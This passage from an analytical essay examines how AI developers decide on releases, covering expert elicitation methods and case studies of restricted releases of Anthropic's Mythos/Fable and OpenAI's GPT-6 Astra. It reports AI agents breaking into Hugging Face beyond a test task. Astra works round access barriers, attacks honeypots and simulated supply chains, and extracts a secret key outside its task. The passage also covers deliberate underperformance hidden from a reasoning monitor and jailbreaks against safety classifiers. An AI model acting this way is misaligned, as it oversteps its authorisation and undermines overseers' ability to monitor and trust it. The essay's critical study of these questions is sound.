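4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights, though they can add test questions and use Cooke's.

Asking experts for their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess helps reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts don't have to agree, and the discussion is mainly for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence.

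### SSHAC and the range of defensible views

The NRC uses a more elaborate procedure for earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States, one for the NRC and one for the electricity industry, gave very different results for the same sites. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. The committee concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

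The committee's procedure has four levels, from a small team reviewing the literature to several teams working in parallel. At Level 3, a common choice for nuclear sites, it works roughly as follows:

1. A team of evaluators collects the data, and specialists explain them at a first workshop.
2. At a second workshop, proponents of competing models defend them, and the evaluators question them.
3. The evaluators, who must set aside any model of their own, build a set of models and give each a weight according to how well the evidence supports it.
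4. At a third workshop they see which choices affect the result most, and revise their work.
5. An independent peer review panel follows the project from the start and states in writing whether the team considered the full range of views and justified its weights.

The evaluators aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, and they don't have to agree on one model. They include a defensible view even if only one scientist holds it. The weights are not a count of votes, so a popular view can get a low weight.

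Averaging across models would change the decision about the earlier example chatbot. It added 0.09 attacks a year if the number of attackers was fixed, and about 0.24 if its reputation attracted new ones. Suppose evaluators gave the fixed-attacker model a weight of 0.7 and the other model 0.3. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.135, which is above a limit of 0.1, although the likelier model's estimate is below it. A team that used only the likelier model would have approved the chatbot and left the other model out of its file.

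A Level 3 study of a nuclear site can take years, and a company could not repeat a study that long for every model. But the number of would-be attackers and how long they persist do not depend much on which version of a chatbot is on sale. Developers could pay for one thorough study of those questions, share it, and use a quicker IDEA panel for whatever is new about each model.

### Panels on AI risk

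Several groups have begun to adapt these methods. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried using experts to turn AI test scores into risk estimates. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, developed this into a general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The procedure breaks an attack into parts, and experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate how each part would change if AI could perform tasks of a given difficulty. After testing a new model's abilities, a developer can look up an estimate for it in the resulting table.

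To save time and money, SaferAI also ran panels of simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as specialists. In the companion study of cyber attacks, Barrett and colleagues compared simulated and human panels on a model of ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated that AI able to do a harder task would add less help than AI able to do an easier one, which makes no sense. Barrett and colleagues also warn that the total risk calculated from the simulated experts' estimates may be systematically too low.

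Agreement with human experts is a limited test of a simulated panel, because the experts may be wrong and a language model trained on their writing probably shares many of their mistakes. It is also awkward to ask a developer's model how dangerous that developer's models are. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) concentrates on how to evaluate simulated panels, which seems the right priority before anyone uses one to approve a release.

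The pressure to use simulated experts comes from a shortage of human ones. Participants at a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that ordinary elicitation would work well for AI, because there are few experts, hardly any of them know both AI development and the field at risk, and the procedures are expensive. The institute's panel had the same gap in expertise, since its members knew a great deal about biology but misjudged the timing of AI progress by years.

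### No catastrophes to test against

Cooke's model depends on test questions, and nobody can write 20 of them about epidemics caused with a chatbot's help. Waiting to see which forecaster is right is also impractical. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 0.005 per cent, a hundred years without an epidemic would favour the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.3.

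The best reply is to test experts on the parts of the problem where answers can be checked, such as the results of laboratory trials or how soon AI will pass a given test. Parry and colleagues did something close to this when they picked out the 15 respondents who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. The group contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Its median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for all respondents.

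But the middle half of those 15 estimates still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a factor of more than 70. Selecting people who were good at predicting a laboratory trial left most of the disagreement about outbreaks in place, presumably because much of it concerns who would attack and whether a virus would spread. Test questions are useful for exposing overconfident experts, but they can't establish that anyone is a good judge of catastrophic risk.

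Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. If every expert makes the same mistake, every method of combining their answers will reproduce it, and a narrow range will make the mistake look like knowledge. The NRC's engineers all missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and a perfectly run panel of the same engineers would have missed it too. Test questions help a little, since low scores across the panel suggest that its members don't know enough. Panels can also include outsiders, although the superforecasters were as wrong as the biologists about how soon AI would match the virologists. SSHAC's peer reviewers can ask what is missing, but they usually come from the same profession as the panel.

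An average can also hide a minority view that is correct. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1 per cent and the tenth, who has seen evidence of a new method of attack, puts it at 5 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent. The mean is about 0.6 per cent, which reflects the tenth estimate but would be the same if the 5 per cent were a typing error. Readers can distinguish the two only if they know the expert's reasons. IDEA lets the expert explain before the others answer again, and SSHAC requires the evaluators to address the argument whether or not it persuades anyone. With either method, the published result should include every estimate and the reasons for the outliers, so that the tenth expert's dissent is on record, roughly as Unger's was at the FDA.

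### How much risk to accept

Suppose two members of a release committee accept the 2025 study's median estimates. They agree that with precautions in place, AI would raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The study defines a large epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people, so the 0.1-point increase means at least 100 expected deaths a year.

One member would accept this because she expects AI to save far more lives through medical research. The other would not, because the people who might die have not agreed to the risk. He points out that the added risk, 1 in 1,000 a year, is five times the British limit for an accident that could kill 50 people at one site. Neither has made a mistake about biology, though they could argue about whether a worldwide technology should meet a standard meant for a single site.

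Expert elicitation cannot help resolve disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. There is no true answer against which to test the experts' calibration, and averaging their opinions would amount to holding a vote. A virologist's knowledge justifies giving her more influence than others over the estimate of how many novices could make a virus, but not over the decision about how many deaths are worth risking. Righetti likewise accepts that analysis cannot resolve the tension between innovation and safety, though it can make the choice more transparent.

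Experts can disagree about how likely harm is or about how much risk is acceptable, and the two are easily confused in practice. An expert who thinks a model should be released may give a lower probability than they believe, and a worried colleague may give a higher one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges both questions at once when it finds that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a record of a split in the group might not show whether the minority doubted the evidence or wanted a lower risk. A company could avoid this by asking a panel only for probabilities and reasons. Before the panel reports, whoever is accountable for the release would write down the limit and whether the median, the mean or some more cautious figure must fall below it.

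## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: different access for different safeguards

A release committee that cannot agree on how much risk to accept may still agree on a conditional release, limited to certain users or functions. Anthropic used both kinds of limit in 2026 with its Mythos models. It thought the first of these models was too good at hacking to offer to the public.

### Mythos Preview and its 50 or so users

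In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at writing software also makes it good at breaking software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

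Anthropic gave Mythos Preview for defensive use to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted.

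The restriction gave defenders a head start. Once a partner has found and patched a flaw, an attacker who gets a similar model later can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the patch. The human body can't be patched like software, so delay doesn't reduce the risk from a model that helps with biological weapons in the same way.

Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", but it did not say how it would measure reliability.

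### One model, two products

The general release came on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The company released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. It also planned a third arrangement for vetted biologists.

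| Version | Users | Help with hacking | Help with biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Allowed | Mostly blocked |
| Biology programme (planned) | A small number of vetted researchers | Blocked | Allowed |

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. More than 95 per cent of early sessions never triggered this fallback. Because a false alarm only means the user gets a somewhat weaker answer, Anthropic could block requests broadly. It conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first, but said it had wanted to open access safely "as soon as we could".

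The fallback model, Opus 4.8, still has considerable ability to attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which breaks attacks on a web browser's code into 16 steps. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed 78 per cent of the steps, Mythos Preview 69 per cent and Opus 4.8 40 per cent. The fallback therefore removes only the new model's advantage over one that was already on sale.

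At first, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building rival AI models without telling users when the limit applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with the same visible fallback it used elsewhere. Users can't report a mistaken restriction if they don't know it exists, and they may blame their own work for the poor results.

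Anthropic's case for the general release rested mainly on tests of the cyber classifiers. Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. On ExploitBench, where the model did not try to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The institute had broken every system it had tested, so this was a reason to give it more time. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that it could make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it would catch them before anyone used them on a large scale.

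### Just short of the threshold

Anthropic was also worried about biological weapons. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help novices make known ones, as it had treated every leading model since Claude Opus 4. It was harder to judge whether Mythos 5 had reached the next threshold, for models that can replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, but said this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

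The strongest evidence of danger came from a harmless exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. These results suggest that the model made up for the missing expertise, but all six teams used it, so differences in how well they used it, or luck, could also explain them.

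Anthropic gave two main reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model rarely had ideas that experts considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it would carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In another trial, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. A capable team might correct these weaknesses, and Anthropic expected the model to raise such a team's chances of success.

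The wording of the threshold mattered as much as the evidence. Anthropic had revised it on 26 May, two weeks before the release, "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the earlier wording, which *CB Threat Models* reproduces, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, it is whether the model can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic found significant uplift, which would have been hard to reconcile with a "no" under the old test, at least on the question of help. The new test is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far worse weapons. But Anthropic changed the test just before a close call, and readers could better judge the result if Anthropic had published the answer under both versions.

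The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination, after Anthropic's experts had written up their findings and collected internal feedback.

A finding that the model had crossed the threshold might not have changed the release much, since Anthropic had already blocked most biology and chemistry requests as a precaution. But it would have made the model's security harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own recommendation that, for models above the threshold, developers make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic admitted that a determined, sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not believe that such states were making this a priority. Overall, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but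 higher than for any earlier model.

### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* claimed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the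 finding narrow and said that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. These were Anthropic's own tests, but it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and officials published nothing to contradict it. Still, the government reasonably worried that a trick that works on a harmless request might also work on a harmful one, and nobody could rule this out within an hour or two.

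They also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response. A source close to the company said the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Several of Fox Business's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI, signed a week before the launch. If so, both sides knew the release would be a test but apparently hadn't settled what would count as failing it.

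The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

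Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presented these promises as the reason the government relented. Mythos 5 came back in stages, starting with a group of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June.

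By then, the government was itself using restricted access as a tool. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### The 5.1 models

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 was reserved for vetted organisations, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Anthropic again found that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

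MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence for this finding, points out that the finding depends on labour-intensive tests. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for the threshold since May. Human trials are more realistic than automated tests, but they are small, with only five or six teams each, and a company that releases a new model every few months will struggle to repeat them on a larger scale.

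### The case for releasing to a few

Restricting access can reduce risk more than a good classifier. With its safeguards, the first version of the example chatbot gave full help to four of 200 would-be attackers and added 0.036 attacks a year. Suppose the developer instead gives a version without safeguards to 50 vetted laboratories, and one of the 200 attackers gets in with a stolen password. The chatbot then adds 0.009 attacks a year, a quarter as many, and the laboratories' scientists get its full abilities. The advantage disappears if four attackers get in, and a thief who sells access to one stolen account can let in many people.

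The developer can also watch 50 customers more closely than it could watch millions, and cut one off without disrupting the rest. Anthropic applied similar monitoring to everyone using its Mythos-class models, keeping their traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

A limited release is also supposed to produce evidence. Vetted users can show what a model is good for, how often it fails and which harmless requests it refuses, but not how it holds up against criminals, because the vetting keeps criminals out. Two quiet months with Glasswing partners were therefore weak evidence about whether Fable 5 would be safe in public. Red-teamers could test how well it resisted misuse before release, and Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days of the release.

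### The case against

Vetting doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, and a stolen copy has no classifiers. A small release might even encourage theft, because foreign governments learn from it that the model is worth having and that they can't buy it. The leak of a draft about Mythos was only a website error, but it shows that a company guarding a dangerous model can still make simple mistakes.

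Restricted access is also unfair to those left out. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies, which could look for flaws in their own products months before a small software firm or a foreign hospital could. Some of the benefit reaches others, since millions of people use Apple's and Microsoft's products and open-source software, but an organisation that runs its own unusual software gets no help. The AI developer also ends up deciding which companies are safer than their competitors. The export controls made the inequality worse by excluding people because of their nationality, whatever they planned to do.

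Anthropic also faced pressure to widen access. In roughly two months, it went from giving access to about 50 organisations to releasing a product it described as reaching hundreds of millions of people. The pressure did not obviously produce weak safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, and it chose to block too much rather than too little. But each blocked request gives a paying customer a reason to complain, and Anthropic promised to narrow the classifiers after the launch. Safeguards that are strict on release day may be looser six months later without anyone making a new decision about the risk. Drug regulators have the opposite problem with accelerated approval, because a company that already has the whole market has little reason to finish the trial.

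### What would lift or tighten each condition

A condition is easier to defend against this pressure if someone wrote down beforehand what would change it. The table compares what Anthropic and the government said in advance.

| Condition | What would loosen it | What would tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse", with no measure given | Nothing stated |
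| Fable 5's block on hacking | Better classifiers with fewer false alarms, with no target | Nothing specific at launch; a draft scale for rating jailbreaks three weeks later |
| Fable 5's block on most biology and chemistry | Narrower classifiers "as soon as possible" | Nothing stated |
| Mythos 5 for vetted users | Gradual expansion in consultation with the US government | Nothing stated |
| The ban on foreign nationals | Nothing in the letter, according to Anthropic's account of it | Nothing in the letter |

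Anthropic usually said which direction it hoped to move in, but never what result would allow or forbid the move. In June it decided that its safeguards were "robust enough", but outsiders had no standard from April against which to check that decision.

The draft scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is the closest thing to a rule. It would score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first. With an agreed scale, the government and Anthropic could have argued about the score rather than each other's attitude. But the proposal commits Anthropic to immediate action only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak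 already being used to devastate power grids or banks, and it sets no score at which a model should be restricted.

A developer could easily go further. Before giving Mythos Preview to its partners, Anthropic could have announced that it would not release the model generally until UK AISI had spent, say, 200 hours on the final safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It could have added that if one appeared later and went unfixed for more than two days, Anthropic would restrict the affected function to vetted users again until it had fixed the problem. People could dispute these numbers, but they would do so in April, before customers were waiting. UK AISI's partial success in June would then have had a definite consequence, and Anthropic would have had to wait for the institute to finish.

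## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one restricted release and one refusal

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-6 Astra in a long system card, but the account of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision comes from the press.

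### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on an unreleased model other than Astra. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of its models than on its own experiments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools.

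OpenAI had a second warning that month. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Evidence about Astra arrived in early August. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the morning after staff concluded they could not rule out the Critical level.

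| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | Restarted its large frontier training run, which it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
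| 3 September | Released Astra and published the system card |

### The missing Critical standard

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Version 2 also said OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had not yet written that standard.

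OpenAI came closest to writing a standard for sufficient safeguards on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish. They also had to "rapidly detect and contain" seriously harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI gave no figure for "robustly" or "rapidly", and it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had likewise published how it interpreted "robust to persistent attempts" together with its finding that it had complied.

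Some Astra training and testing continued in August, before that date, under the stricter controls. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that its August security requirements themselves specified the safeguards needed during development. It could also argue that the halt applied only once it had formally designated a model Critical, but this argument is weaker. Such a rule would let a developer keep training a possibly Critical model while it gathered the evidence, which is when it knows least about the danger.

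Some of those requirements were quite exact. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unlike most adequacy standards, these rules have a measure, a limit and a consequence. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20 per cent. But the rules apply to activity inside the company, and there is no equally exact rule for how much misuse by customers OpenAI would tolerate.

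By August the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. OpenAI therefore judged Astra under its existing thresholds, two weeks after writing that future models needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

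### Why Astra counted as Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a browser test. Mythos 5 had completed 78 per cent of the steps on the same test, though the two companies may score it differently. OpenAI distrusted the result because Astra had probably seen some of the old flaws during training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorised. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version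 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most direct evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke through the protections of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

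Outside testers found less than OpenAI did. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Two successes in OpenAI's laboratory are also weak evidence for the "many" that the threshold requires. OpenAI could have cited these doubts to keep Astra at the High level, and it deserves credit for choosing the stricter classification.

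### Who can use which functions

OpenAI restricted Astra mainly by limiting what it will do. The standard version refuses most requests to write an attack, even as a demonstration, while vetted defenders can get more help through the Daybreak Blue programme. On OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a demonstration attack, and the Daybreak Blue version 92 per cent. For simulated attacks authorised by the target's owner, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. On a set of more advanced requests, Daybreak Blue users got full help with only 3.5 per cent.

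OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity work first, then expand Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the interrupted work could include long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI's conditions for widening access are as vague as Anthropic's were for Mythos. It wants "more precise safeguards" and stronger verification of users, but doesn't say what result would be enough. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card covering a new product, "dots", which are agents powered by Astra that run all the time. The company had warned in July that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so Astra's safeguards need to be judged separately for this use.

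### How hard Astra is to misuse

The model itself now refuses more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts aimed at hacking, and Sol refused 59 per cent. Programs designed to attack earlier OpenAI models generated these prompts, which partly explains Sol's poor result. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks.

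OpenAI then tested the model together with its classifiers. One part of this automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which customers cannot do. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI put fixes in place and was still testing them when it published the card.

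Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks, and OpenAI reported that none of them found one meeting its criteria. The criteria cover how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability it preserves. The result does not rule out jailbreaks that are narrower or that make the model less capable.

This is a stronger record than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI launched with known universal jailbreaks still unfixed in one of its monitors. But OpenAI again did not say which findings would have delayed the launch. When it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, it was still running a new round of red-teaming. The later results may well have been reassuring, but a bad one would have forced the company to retract a public announcement.

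### Alignment tests that disagree

The safeguards also had to cover a model that attacks something on its own initiative. OpenAI ran several tests of whether Astra would respect limits on its work, all without the product's safeguards. One test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by placing a tempting target, or honeypot, beside a very difficult hacking task. UK AISI ran a separate simulation in which a hacking exercise had gone badly and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

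The system card reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 such runs, or 12 per cent. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave higher figures, which the institute itself published later in September. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The two rates for Astra differ too much to come from the same runs counted in the same way.

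| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked OpenAI's honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Seriously overstepped in simulated office programming | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in UK AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra behaves better than Sol in OpenAI's four tests but much worse in UK AISI's. A difference in skill may explain part of this, because the institute counted completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. The test situations also differ. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the effect of that training may not have carried over to a simulated internet full of other people's software. Six days after the release, OpenAI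 amended the card to stress that an absence of failures in these tests "does not establish" reliability elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that Astra often questioned whether its surroundings in UK AISI's simulation were real, and sometimes correctly concluded that they were not. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had declared part of a real environment to be simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. The institute was running further experiments to distinguish between these possibilities.

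Astra's suspicion that it was being tested also weakens the favourable results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41 per cent of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of bad behaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

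### From the simulation to the product

A test without classifiers measures what the model tends to do and what it can do. Estimating the danger from the product also requires knowing how often users put Astra in a situation like the test, and how often the safeguards would fail to stop harmful behavior.

In an invented example, one session in 100,000 resembles UK AISI's simulation, and the safeguards miss 5 per cent of attacks. At the institute's attack rate of 29.2 per cent, 100 million sessions would produce 100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.05 = 14.6 missed attacks. At the system card's rate of 12 per cent, there would be six. Of the three rates, the simulation provides only the attack rate. A high attack rate without classifiers is therefore compatible with a safe product only if the safeguards are very reliable or the situation is very rare.

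When the instructions in the same tests more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent), about a thirtieth of the earlier rate. This suggests an easy precaution for OpenAI's own experiments, but the company cannot rely on millions of customers to write such limits into their instructions.

For customers, OpenAI relies partly on a new monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to exceed the user's instructions. The monitor runs while the agent is working, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API, because they contain nothing that identifies them as part of the same conversation.

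### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing than Sol's does, mostly because Astra writes less of it. Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow an unusual rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases of a certain length, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the model before Sol.

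A model with this skill could hide a plan. OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this from a monitor that read only its reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. UK AISI also found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. It estimated that these problems would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for those Sol could solve, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

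In most of these tests, OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitor. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the honeypot, and OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide long chains of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But in one experiment, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor then missed some attacks.

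OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because the model behaved better in its alignment tests. That argument is partly circular, because the tests are convincing only if Astra was not faking good behaviour for the testers, and its written reasoning was one of the main ways to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes that the company needs ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

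OpenAI promised in the system card not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give the limit. It already measures the relevant abilities for each model, so it could have named a score at which it would not release the next model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving it, and Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to that account, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

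Most of the tests in the table above measure whether a model stays within scope, and GPT-6 Astra did not always do so either. It worked round barriers in 19 per cent of OpenAI's trials. In the simulated office work, it once extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, although the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. OpenAI still judged it fit for release. Either GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, or it failed a kind of test that OpenAI considers more important, or the company had become stricter within the month. Unless OpenAI publishes comparable results for both models, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and so can't work out how much of this behaviour the company will accept in a model it releases.

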